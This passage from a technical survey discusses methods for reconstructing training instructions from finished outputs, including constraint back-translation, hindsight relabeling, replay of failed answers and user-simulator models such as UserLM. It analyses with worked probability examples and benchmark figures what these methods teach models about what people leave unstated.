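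Comparing the main points of two texts is more forgiving than requiring the same restaurant, but it also favors detailed instructions. If a model answers "how do I get limescale out of my kettle" by recommending citric acid instead of vinegar, the check could reject a request that people really make. The instruction that specifies vinegar, 120 words and the number of rinses would pass easily.

Current methods require that sort of detail. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) require each instruction to give the text's genre, length, key points, structure and narrative voice, much as constraint back-translation adds requirements to fit a finished answer. They also generate a persona, but it describes the intended writer rather than the person asking. A model then answers the instruction, and they keep the pair only if the answer agrees with the page on its main points. *BridgeAlign*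 (2026) uses a similar test and rejects an instruction that lacks the original's core content and key characters, although someone who asks for a story often hopes the writer will come up with the characters.

The check improves the data. Peng and colleagues' model averaged 51.3 across eight groups of tests without it and 55.2 with it. More than half of the gain came from tests on long texts, and the score for following instructions stayed at 38.7. That score rose to 47.7 only when the researchers also showed the page to the model that wrote the final answers.

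*HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing ability, also reconstructs instructions from existing texts. A language model summarizes a human-written text, and the summary becomes part of the instruction. A model can do well on such a test by expanding a summary, which is a narrower skill than writing something for a person who has only a vague idea of what they want.

### Starting from requests people have made

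Another approach is to collect requests first and then match them to pages that answer them. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) does this with about 18 million requests from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing training collections. A small model turns each request into a template by replacing the specifics with labeled blanks. The kettle question might become "how do I get [type of deposit] out of my [household item]". The system then searches for templates that suit a given page, fills in the blanks from the page, and takes at least 80 percent of the answer directly from its text.

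Most of the wording therefore comes from people, which helps with the speaker model. The system also picks short and long templates in the proportions found in real chat logs. The prior over intents is only partly right, because the pages determine the topics, and few people may ask about a subject that is common on the web. Filling in the blanks can still copy a detail such as "Oregon" from the page. In the last step, a model again rates pairs from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the answer addresses the query without irrelevant or repetitive material. Patel and colleagues report that models trained from scratch on this data gave better answers than models trained on the original pages.

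*Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (October 2026) has a model consider the speaker before it writes anything. The paper is about search, where developers need queries to go with documents. Its prompt shows the model a few real queries with relevant documents, followed by the question "Who is the real-world entity producing this type of query?" The model must then work out which details of a document such a person would include, leave out or change. For the surgery page, this could well have removed Oregon. But the method needs some real queries to learn from, and for most web pages nobody has recorded what readers were looking for.

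## Constraints added or deleted to fit a finished answer

A web page comes with no request at all. Other training data has a request, but the answer may miss something the person asked for, or have a length, format and style that she never mentioned. A developer can pay for a better answer or edit the request until the answer satisfies it, which is cheaper. Editing means adding constraints that the answer already meets, reversing the ones it fails, or deleting them. (A constraint is a requirement on top of the main task, such as a word limit.)

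Suppose the manager of an apartment building asks a model for a notice telling residents to keep bicycles out of the stairwell. She gives five constraints: the notice must be under 100 words, mention Friday's fire inspection, sound polite, name no apartment and include a Portuguese translation. The model writes a polite notice of 140 words, in English only, that mentions the inspection and names no apartment. It meets three constraints and fails two. Published methods would pair it with requests like these:

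| Edit | Request paired with the notice | What a pragmatic listener would infer |
|---|---|---|
| adding | the main task, plus "use 120 to 160 words in two paragraphs, include the word 'inspection' and avoid question marks" | she has a fixed space to fill and something against questions |
| reversing the whole request | "get this task wrong", followed by the task and all five constraints | she needs an example of a bad notice |
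| reversing each failed constraint | the three constraints it met, plus "use at least 100 words and no Portuguese" | a short notice won't do, and Portuguese speakers already have their own |
| deleting | the main task and the three constraints it met | she has no strong view on length, and the residents read English |

The notice fulfils all four requests. Only the last request sounds like something a building manager would send, and many managers who sent it would still want a shorter notice than this one.

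### Adding what the answer already has

In *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) made training data for requests with many constraints by adding constraints to fit finished answers. Developers usually write the constraints first and have a strong model answer them, but even strong models missed some. Finding constraints that an existing answer meets is easier.

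The researchers built the Crab dataset from 4,500 pairs of requests and answers in four existing collections. Llama 3 70B listed constraints each answer met, using 13 types as a guide, and checked its list against the answer. Scripts handled six types that are easy to count, such as the number of words or the punctuation marks the answer never uses. For length, a script counted the words and wrote a random range around the result. For most requests, the researchers then drew six to eight constraints at random and shuffled them. Crab has 13,500 examples, with an average of 7.1 constraints each.

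They also trained their models in reverse, to predict the constraints from the request and the answer. Without this step, the average score across two benchmarks fell from 48.9 to 47.3.

Crab probably accounts for only about 8 of the 29 points that Mistral 7B gained on IFEval, a set of requests with constraints that a script can check. The model rose from 25.2 to 54.5, but its training data also included ShareGPT conversations, and a Mistral model trained on those alone had scored 46.3. On FollowBench, which has a wider range of constraints, the model trained with Crab met 55.9 percent of constraints, compared with 53.8 percent for the one trained on ShareGPT alone.

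In one published example, someone had asked for an easy "J Perm", a sequence of moves for solving a Rubik's Cube, that would suit a beginner. The method generated constraints from the answer, including at least 160 words, at most 25 words per sentence, no question marks, and the phrase "complicated finger tricks". None of these has much to do with solving a cube, though some may not have reached the final request because the list dates from before the random draw.

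Two of the constraints don't fit the answer. One requires every word to have at least 15 characters, which almost no English sentence could satisfy. The template may have been meant to read "at most". The other, in a rewritten request, asks for ten moves or fewer. That limit comes from a mistake in the answer, which gives the length of its sequence as ten moves when the printed sequence has 13.

The remaining constraints are true of the answer but still misleading. Every text has a word count, a paragraph count, and punctuation marks it never uses. By Grice's maxim of quantity, a listener assumes that a speaker who mentions one of these features cares about it. Suppose one person in a thousand objects to question marks and half of those say so, while only one in a million of everyone else mentions them. Then there is a 99.8 percent chance that someone who writes "no question marks" objects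 to them. In Crab, 21.6 percent of the examples received a punctuation constraint because a script detected which marks were missing, so the same words there are not evidence of what a speaker wants.

Qi and colleagues chose their types of constraint by looking at 200 real conversations, but how often each type appears depends on what the model and scripts could find in the answers. The method generated a constraint on grammatical structure for 99 percent of the examples and one on literary devices for 92 percent.

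Adding constraints to fit a finished answer may do little harm if a model is only learning to obey them. A person who types "no question marks" means it, and practice with such requests should help the model comply. But the data is a poor guide to what people want or how they ask, because a model trained in reverse on Crab, to generate constraints from answers, learns to present almost any feature of an answer as something the user wanted.

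The method also misses constraints that people do need to state. Crab's model did much worse on style constraints, such as writing like Shakespeare, than a model trained on data whose constraints were written before the answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that the existing answers varied too little in style. People mostly specify a style when they expect the usual answer to lack it, so constraints taken from usual answers will rarely include those requests.

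### What people thought of the added constraints

For Crab, the researchers reviewed 50 examples and reported little noise, but gave no figure. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check, in which several of the same researchers took part. Of 200 constraints generated from answers in this way, 195 were consistent with the answer. Both audits checked whether answers met the constraints, but not whether anyone would have wanted those constraints.

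In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had online workers write constraints for 25 news-writing tasks and had a model write constraints from one finished article per task. Two judges compared the sets for naturalness and preferred the human set 59 percent of the time and the model's 36 percent. The model's constraints were often too specific, such as a requirement to open with high school students walking out of class across Alaska. The researchers point out that people who ask for an article usually don't know its details yet.

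The remedy was to have the model write only constraints that two similar articles both meet. The opening then became a scene of students at a protest, and the judges preferred the model's set 46 percent of the time and the human set 40 percent. A detail that one article has by accident is unlikely to appear in the other. Similarly, in the restaurant example, suppose the same request led the agent to Umi one night and to a different sushi restaurant the next. That would rule out "Umi only" and give "any sushi place" a probability of 93 percent. Two similar articles are weaker evidence than two results of one request, but they still help separate what matters from what is accidental.

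These preferences are only suggestive, because the two judges agreed on just 60 percent of their judgments (a kappa of 0.31). Every request also had 39 constraints, far more than most people would write.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for constraints that nobody would need to state. They had a model write each article from the main task alone and checked which constraints it met anyway. It met 20 to 30 percent of those taken from one article and 50 to 60 percent of those shared by two. One shared constraint was to include detailed accounts of the middle of events. The researchers had a model replace these with harder ones, and the judges still preferred the model's sets of constraints, by 48 percent to 41.

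*CAIR* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to add constraints. A model answers a simple request, then a judge model compares the answer with a human-written document and turns a difference between them into a new constraint. This repeats up to five times, much as a person adds demands after a disappointing first draft. A model then writes a new answer to the finished request. The differences can still be accidents of the document, but each constraint at least requires something the model wouldn't have done unprompted.

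Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 8B model on 10,000 examples from each of several datasets. On FollowBench, the model met every constraint in 41.0 percent of cases before this training, 39.9 percent after training on Crab and 50.7 percent after training on their data. The answers in their data came from a much larger model, which may explain part of the lead. But the model reached only 44.7 percent when trained on a version of their data without the added constraints, so the constraints also seem to have helped.

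Unneeded constraints can also make answers worse. In the 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues, models first solved problems in math, question answering and programming. The researchers then took five constraints from each correct answer, added them to the problem and had the same model try again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 91.4 percent of its previously solved problems right again, and GPT-4.1 mini got 76.3 percent. Newer models have since replaced both.

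Almost any change of wording would cause some of that loss, because the test includes only problems that a model had already solved. In math, six models kept an average of 94.6 percent of their successes when the researchers only padded the problem to the same length, and 89.4 percent when they added the constraints. About half the loss in math therefore seems to come from the constraints. A person who never cared about the number of paragraphs could get a wrong answer because that constraint was added to her request.

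### Reversing what the answer failed

Hindsight relabeling reached language models in 2023. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, named their version Hindsight Instruction Relabeling. It repeats a simple loop:

1. The model receives a problem with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and it samples several varied answers.
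2. A script compares each final answer with the known solution. If the answer is wrong, the script changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
3. The model trains on all the pairs as examples of instructions carried out properly, and the loop starts again with the updated model.

The training also includes a contrastive loss, which penalizes the model if an output would be just as likely under other instructions. Write *y*ᵢ for an output and *u*ᵢ for its instruction together with the problem. For a batch of pairs, the loss is

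L = −Σᵢ log [π(yᵢ | uᵢ) / Σₖ π(yᵢ | uₖ)]

where *k* runs over every instruction and problem in the batch. Ordinary training compares different outputs for one instruction, but here the sum in the denominator keeps the output fixed and compares instructions. The fraction is the posterior from the restaurant booking with equal priors. If requests for Umi, for any sushi place and for any restaurant were equally common, the fraction for "Umi only" would be 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/20), or 0.77.

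The loss discourages a model from giving the same output regardless of the instruction, but it is less suited to requests that leave something open. An agent could lower its loss on the Umi booking by avoiding Umi whenever someone asks for any sushi place, even though Umi would suit that person. This matters less for problems with one correct answer. The paper's ablations remove parts of the method one at a time but never remove this loss, so its contribution is unknown.

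The test used 12 reasoning tasks from a collection called BigBench and Flan-T5-large, a small model from 2022. Averaging the published task scores gives these results:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 26.8 |
| standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 34.7 |
| the model's correct answers only | 56.2 |
| correct answers and relabeled wrong ones | 67.7 |
| reference answers from the dataset | 64.1 |

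Over half of the relabeling method's lead over training on correct answers alone comes from two tasks that involve tracking five or seven objects as people swap them. The results still showed that failures could be useful training data. But the new instruction barely describes a failure. It doesn't specify that a wrong answer should be plausible, as a teacher writing a multiple-choice test might want, and a notice that meets three of the manager's constraints gets the same label as one that meets none.

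*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reverses individual constraints. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. If a request has several constraints, the preferred answer may still fail one that the other answer meets, and the model could learn to ignore that constraint. When the preferred answer fails a constraint, the method therefore replaces that constraint with its opposite, so that the answer meets every constraint. For example, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words".

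Without reversing constraints, five attempts by Llama 3.1 8B at a request with five or more constraints gave a usable pair with a perfect answer only 23 percent of the time. On SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps to its standing instructions through a conversation, the model trained with reversed constraints averaged 67.1, compared with 62.5 for ordinary DPO. Training hardly changed its math and programming scores.

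Huang and colleagues argue that learning a constraint is not fundamentally different from learning its opposite. That is reasonable when the goal is to fulfil constraints, since a model that can keep a text under 200 words can presumably also keep it over 200. But speakers are much more likely to intend one than the other. Many people want a notice of under 100 words, and hardly anyone insists on more than 100. If one answer in a pair meets a constraint and the other fails it, the method trains on both versions of the request, so the data still includes the constraint that somebody might have wanted.

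### Deleting what the answer failed

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, delete the failed constraints. Their method, Hindsight instruction Replay, has a similar name but comes from a different group. It addresses the problem that, in reinforcement learning, a weak model rarely gets a reward if its answer must meet every constraint. Partial credit makes rewards more frequent, but the manager's notice would then get 0.6 for meeting three of five constraints, and so would a notice that met a different three.

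For each request, the model writes six answers. Scripts check the countable constraints, and a judge model checks the others. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. The method then picks two failed answers to reuse, choosing those with the highest

F(y) = D(y) + λ × C(y)

where C(y) is the share of constraints met and D(y) is the entropy of the answer, which is higher if the model was less certain about each next token. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5 percent with every training step. Early in training this favors varied answers, and later it favors answers that nearly succeeded.

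For each chosen answer, the method copies the request without the failed constraints and gives the answer a reward of 1 under the copy. The original pair stays in the data with its reward of 0. If the method picked the bicycle notice, the model would train on it twice, once as a failure with five constraints and once as a success with three.

Zhang and colleagues show how this amounts to learning two kinds of preference. Write *u* for the full request and *u′* for the shortened one. For the full request, *y*ʷ is a successful answer and *y*ˡ a failed one, and *y*ʳ is a failed answer that the method reuses. The training objective, averaged over requests and answers, is then

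J = [α₁ π(yʷ | u) − β₁ π(yˡ | u)] + [α₂ π(yʳ | u′) − β₂ π(yʳ | u)]

where the α and β weights are positive and depend on the rewards. The first bracket compares two answers to the same request (response-level preference). The second compares two requests for the same answer (instruction-level preference), as the contrastive loss did in 2023. It makes the reused answer more likely under the shortened request and less likely under the full one.

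The proof separates the reused failures from the other answers. Each reused failure appears twice, with weights of opposite sign. The proof omits a limit on the size of each update and treats all the tokens in an answer alike. One step also seems to leave an extra factor of π in the result, so the exact formula is doubtful. The signs don't depend on that step, because reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

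An earlier paper, *Suri* (2024), also compared two instructions for the same text, but without deleting anything. It used GPT-4-turbo to write a main goal and about ten constraints for each of many long texts, and its training contrasted each instruction with a corrupted copy.

Zhang and colleagues tested replay on seven benchmarks that measure how often a model meets every constraint in a request. The averages of the published scores are:

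| Model | Before training | Partial credit | Replay of random failures | Replay of chosen failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.2 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

Replay beat partial credit by 2.4 to 3.6 points, and at least half of that lead remained when the method chose the failures at random. The largest gain was Llama's rise from 35.8 to 84.9 on the MulDimIF benchmark. Some of the training requests came from the same project as the benchmark, so this gain may not carry over to other kinds of request. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar types of constraint, Llama rose from 23.8 to 30.4.

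### Wishes that people leave unstated

Deleting a constraint could teach a model to ignore wishes that people hold but don't mention. Under the shortened request, the model earns full reward for a 140-word notice. Many people who send such a request want something shorter and assume the word "notice" makes this clear.

How much harm this does depends on the speaker model. Suppose 70 percent of the people who need this notice want it under 100 words, 60 percent of those don't say so, and people who don't mind about length never mention it. The probability that a request with no word limit comes from someone who wants a short notice is then 0.42/(0.42 + 0.30), or 58 percent. Suppose also that 5 percent want a Portuguese translation, and 95 percent of those ask for it because nobody would guess otherwise. If a request doesn't mention Portuguese, the probability that its sender wanted a translation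 is about 0.3 percent.

Deleting the translation requirement is nearly harmless, but deleting the word limit rewards an answer that most senders wouldn't want. The method can't distinguish between the two because it deletes any constraint the answer failed to meet.

Keeping the original request in training with its reward of 0 protects people who state a length limit, because the model also learns that the notice is too long for them. It doesn't help people who leave the limit out, since the failing reward applies only to the request that includes it. It may even make things worse for them, because the same notice fails when the request says "under 100 words" and succeeds when it doesn't, which could teach the model that length doesn't matter unless someone mentions it.

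A better defense is that the model wrote the 140-word notice while trying to stay under 100 words, and might have written 250 without a limit. Rewarding the 140-word version under the shortened request could then make its answers to such requests shorter, closer to what most senders want. But if the model would otherwise have written less than 140 words, the reward could make its answers longer.

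Developers can also teach a model to respect stated constraints without rewarding a failed answer. *STAIF* (2026) removes or reverses a constraint in a request, has a model answer the altered request, and uses the result as a bad answer to the full request. The manager's notice could likewise serve as a bad answer to the full request, without also counting as a perfect answer to the shortened one.

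All seven benchmarks in the published tests of replay check only constraints that the request states, so they don't show whether a model still meets unstated ones after training. Zhang and colleagues also ran three tests of reasoning and knowledge, on which scores changed by between −2.4 and +2.8 points. People rarely need to say that they want a correct answer, so these results show that the model met one unstated wish about as well after training as before. They don't cover length, tone or language. A direct test would remove from the requests constraints that people usually leave unstated, then count how often the model's answers still meet them before and after training.

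## Real user messages compared with generated ones

Chatbot logs show how people phrase requests, which finished outputs don't. Since 2025, researchers have used these logs to train models that write the user's side of a conversation, and have compared those models with ordinary assistant models playing a user. Playing a user is much like writing an instruction for a finished output, because in both tasks a model has to word a request from a description of what somebody wanted or got.

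### A model trained on the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM on WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. After removing near-duplicates and setting some users aside for testing, they had 343,951 English conversations for training. They trained UserLM to predict each user message and, after the last reply, a marker that ends the conversation, whereas developers normally train a model to predict the assistant's replies.

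The model's predictions also depended on a general intent. GPT-4o read each whole conversation and summarized what the user wanted, leaving out the details, with three handwritten summaries as examples. For the kettle question, the summary might be "get help cleaning a kettle". In early trials, the researchers couldn't steer the model toward a task without an intent, and a fully detailed intent left the model little to do except repeat the details.

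In the notation of the restaurant booking, this is a direct attempt to learn the speaker model S(u | w), using GPT-4o's summary as a substitute for the intent *w*. The substitute is imperfect because the summary can't reliably include a wish the person never typed, and it may include wishes she formed only after reading the replies.

The researchers built UserLM on a base version of Llama 3 because starting from the assistant version gave worse predictions of what people wrote. On a separate collection of conversations, UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4, roughly equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time. The assistant version of the same Llama model, playing a user, had a perplexity of 36.3.

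Naous and colleagues then compared the messages themselves:

| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| words shared with the intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| ending where the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| staying in the role of user | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |

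The variety score detects stock phrasing, but not excess detail. The overlap score ignores common words such as "the" and counts how many of the rest also appear in the intent. Naous and colleagues treat low overlap as a sign that a user reveals the intent gradually, but a model could also score low by stating the whole intent at once in its own words, or by going off topic.

The score for ending penalizes a model for stopping too early or too late. GPT-4o, playing the user, had instructions to stop once the user's goal was met, but it almost never stopped at the right point. To test whether a model stayed in role, the researchers had the user ask a multiple-choice question and the assistant reply that it didn't know and ask for the answer. In most cases, GPT-4o then tried to answer its own question instead of staying in the user's role.

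In simulated conversations about math and programming, a GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6 when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. Some of the drop may reflect flaws in UserLM, though. It conveyed only about 76 percent of the information in the task, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4o, and it invented far more requirements, such as that a function be named "rabbit".

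### How much people say at once

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, measured the gradual approach more directly. They divided each real user's task into sub-goals, the separate pieces of information it contained, and recorded which message revealed each one. People's opening messages covered 56 percent of the sub-goals, compared with 70 to 77 percent for two assistant models playing users. People also used fewer words, a median of 34 per sub-goal compared with 83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026.

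Some of the missing 44 percent may be wishes that users hadn't thought of yet. The sub-goals came from the whole conversation, so a model playing the user starts with a rough outline of where the conversation will end. A model that writes an instruction from a finished output has the same advantage.

But people also hold information back when they know the whole task in advance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people and 31 models that played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, from the same written descriptions. Models tended to give names, email addresses, order numbers and dates all at once, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". People's messages were short 29 percent of the time and polite 15 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent and 49 percent for GPT-4o's.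 The customer-service agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers.

Zhou and colleagues scored each habit by doubling the smaller of the two rates and dividing by their sum. GPT-4o's politeness would get 2 × 15.3/(15.3 + 49.0), or 48 percent. The score compares only averages, so a model could score well even if none of its messages looked like a person's. On an index that combines these scores with task success and ratings of the agent, the best model got 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other groups of people got 92.7.

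UserLM scored only 62.0. It used almost twice as many identifiers per message as people did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It was trained on general intents from chatbot conversations, which probably prepared it poorly for acting out a detailed script. A model of how people write in one setting may therefore poorly predict how they write in another.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations in 16 subject areas. People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, and GPT-5.2 wrote 659. Giving GPT-5.2 a persona suited to the task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic, raised its average to 2,102. UserLM averaged 90 words, partly because the researchers followed its developers' advice and rejected messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. UserLM came closest to people on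 most of the other measures too, but some of the test conversations came from the collection it was trained on.

Messages from a single model may also be too similar. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups conversations by the user's behavior and compares how often each group occurs among real and simulated users. It reports large gaps for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Mixing two simulators that behave differently came closer to real users than using either alone.

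### Detecting unnatural messages

In October 2026, Gul and colleagues tested naturalness on 2,000 tasks with between one and seven sub-goals, simulating four conversations for each. They also introduced UserLM-2.0, which they trained with reinforcement learning to convey the whole task while fooling a detector. They kept retraining the detector so that the model couldn't rely on one trick. The share of conversations that passed as human was:

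| Writer | One sub-goal | Four sub-goals | Seven sub-goals | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 4% | 3% | 10.2% |
| UserLM | 76% | 49% | 29% | 50.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 95% | 68% | 53% | 71.8% |
| people | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A conversation passed if at least one of three detectors gave it even odds or better of being real. The researchers trained one detector separately for each simulator, so it could pick up habits specific to that model. They trained another on all the simulators together, so it was better at catching habits they share. The third, Pangram, is a commercial detector that checks for the style of AI-written text in general. It received only the opening messages, up to the one that brought the total past 100 words, so it is a weak test of how a longer conversation develops.

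The pass rate is a lenient measure. Reinforcement learning raised UserLM-2.0's pass rate from 68.2 to 71.8 percent and its Pangram score from 50.7 to 59.2. But its score from the detector trained on its own messages fell from 25.3 to 9.4, and its score from the shared detector also fell. The training seems to have made the messages sound less like an assistant while adding new patterns that a specialized detector could learn.

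Asking a language model whether a message sounds natural works much less well. When Gul and colleagues used a model's opinion as the reward for naturalness, only 14.0 or 24.5 percent of conversations passed, depending on how they asked the model, compared with 42.0 percent when they used no reward for naturalness.

Other studies have found similar problems. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge gave simulated users a higher average score than the human reference set (0.851 versus 0.772), partly because its scoring guide favored longer exchanges. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model rated the authenticity of user messages. It gave GPT-4o's messages about 90 out of 100 and UserLM's about 50, even though UserLM's were closer in style to what the real users had written. The rating also covered whether a message fitted the user's profile, which may account for some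 of UserLM's low score. Still, a developer who uses a model to filter reconstructed instructions for natural wording may keep the ones that sound most like an assistant.

### What models do about unstated wishes

Even a naturally worded request leaves things out. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one reading, from underspecified ones, which pose a clear problem but omit something needed to solve it. "How do I get limescale out of my kettle" is clear, but it omits what the person has at home to clean it with.

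In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models satisfy unstated requirements. They used three tasks that companies might build products around: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they gathered possible requirements from published prompts, a model's suggestions and errors in models' answers, then kept 20, each considered important by at least one of three annotators. One requirement for travel advice was to warn about the weather.

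Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement appeared equally often. Scripts or a model then checked the answers against all 20. The model's checks agreed with human checks 95.6 percent of the time.

On average, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when it was left out. But in 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The share of such cases was 70.7 percent for requirements about format and 22.9 percent for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as the weather warning.

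Yang and colleagues call this guessing, which may be too generous. A model that begins every answer with a summary will satisfy everyone who wants one, simply because its default happens to match a common preference, without inferring anything about the user.

Models' defaults also change between versions. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. After an update, success fell by more than 20 points on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One 2024 update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce easily skimmed text. Even without an update, success varied from prompt to prompt more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

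Models followed requirements less reliably when the prompt stated all of them. They met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama. Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim can clash with other formatting rules. Others were met less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success rate at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

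A program then searched for the best requirements to state. Its prompts improved Llama's average by 3.8 percent and were over 40 percent shorter, partly because they left out requirements that the model met anyway.

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long lists, but unstated wishes still cause trouble. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents whose instructions left out a constraint or stated it vaguely completed their tasks only 2.1 percentage points less often than agents with full instructions, but their compliance with the constraints was 73.0 points lower. A developer who checked only whether the agent had finished would hardly notice the violations.

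Models often don't ask about missing information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports that research agents usually answered incomplete queries without mentioning any gap, and that when they did notice one, they usually made an assumption instead of asking. When *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the thing a question referred to, models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7 percent of the time.

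Comparing repeated answers doesn't reliably reveal missing information either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with information missing. In 50 to 73 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically, so anyone looking for disagreement would have concluded that the requests were complete. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) tested automatic prompt improvement on math, medical and coding questions and found that it didn't make up for missing information.

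### Training on requests that spell everything out

Reconstructed instructions, like Humpback's long unfiltered ones, often contain more information than the ones people write. Two experiments partly show what a model learns from such instructions, which matters if it will later receive ordinary ones.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. In a study with 283 people, a copy whose simulated user was a role-playing model won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. A copy whose simulated user was a model trained on WildChat messages won 58.1 percent.

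Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant with a role-playing user whose opening message came from a real person. On a benchmark of real requests, it won 55.2 percent of the time (±2.8 points) against the assistant whose simulated user had written every message. Real opening requests seem to help even when a model writes the rest. But the benchmark also drew on WildChat, and real openings differ from generated ones in content as well as wording. The choice between the role-playing user and the WildChat-trained user mattered most for creative writing, role play and editing. It made no clear difference in math or coding, where users leave fewer wishes unstated.

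Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *From Templates to Natural Language*, trained models only on explicit template instructions for arranging shapes on a grid, such as "Place a blue washer in the 2nd row, 2nd column." They then tested the models on instructions people had written, such as "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge." On simple arrangements, the training raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 11 to 78 percent, compared with 98 percent for people. On arrangements with repeated objects, where a phrase like "the bridge" could refer to several things, it rose only from 7 to 15 percent, compared with 76 percent for people. Explicit training clearly carried over to human wording when there was only one way to interpret it. But the repeated arrangements are also harder in themselves, and the study had no comparison model trained on human instructions, so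 it can't show how much of the remaining gap came from the wording.

Beyond these results, the effect on unstated wishes is conjecture. Suppose 80 percent of people who ask how to descale a kettle want to know about rinsing it afterwards, but only 5 percent of those people mention it. Of the requests that don't mention rinsing, 0.76/(0.76 + 0.20), or 79 percent, come from people who want to know about it. If answers covered what people wanted, 79 percent of these requests would get an answer that covers rinsing. But suppose a developer starts from finished answers and writes a request for each that names every feature of the answer. Then no request that omits rinsing would be paired with an answer that covers it. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would leave rinsing out unless the request mentioned it.

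Real models are unlikely to go that far, because they also learn defaults from ordinary text and real conversations, and few datasets specify every feature of an answer. Neither experiment tested whether a milder version of the effect occurs.

Chat logs alone don't reliably show whether an answer lacked something the user wanted, because people don't always complain. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), a model labeled 238,636 follow-up messages from WildChat. It classed 14 percent as criticism, 1 percent as praise and 85 percent as neutral. The neutral messages could include some from people who noticed that something was missing and rephrased their request.

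## Failed agent and robot runs given new tasks

Every conversation in a chat log began because a person wanted something, but developers of web agents often have no record of people using the sites their agents will use. Some developers therefore let an agent click around a site first and have a model write the task afterwards. Others take a run that failed at one task and look for a different task that it did complete.

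### Exploring a website before there is a task

*BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model in several roles. An explorer clicks around a website or tries out a set of tools without an instruction. A labeler reads the run and writes an instruction for it. An agent then starts over and follows that instruction, producing a new run, and a judge decides whether the new run matches the instruction. If it doesn't, the labeler writes an instruction for the new run, and the cycle repeats up to five times. When a user later makes a request, the agent sees the stored examples whose instructions are most similar to the request.

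On ten hard tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small practice web pages, the agent's average score was 46.8 out of 100 without examples, 53.0 with runs that the labeler had labeled once, and 61.0 with the full cycle.

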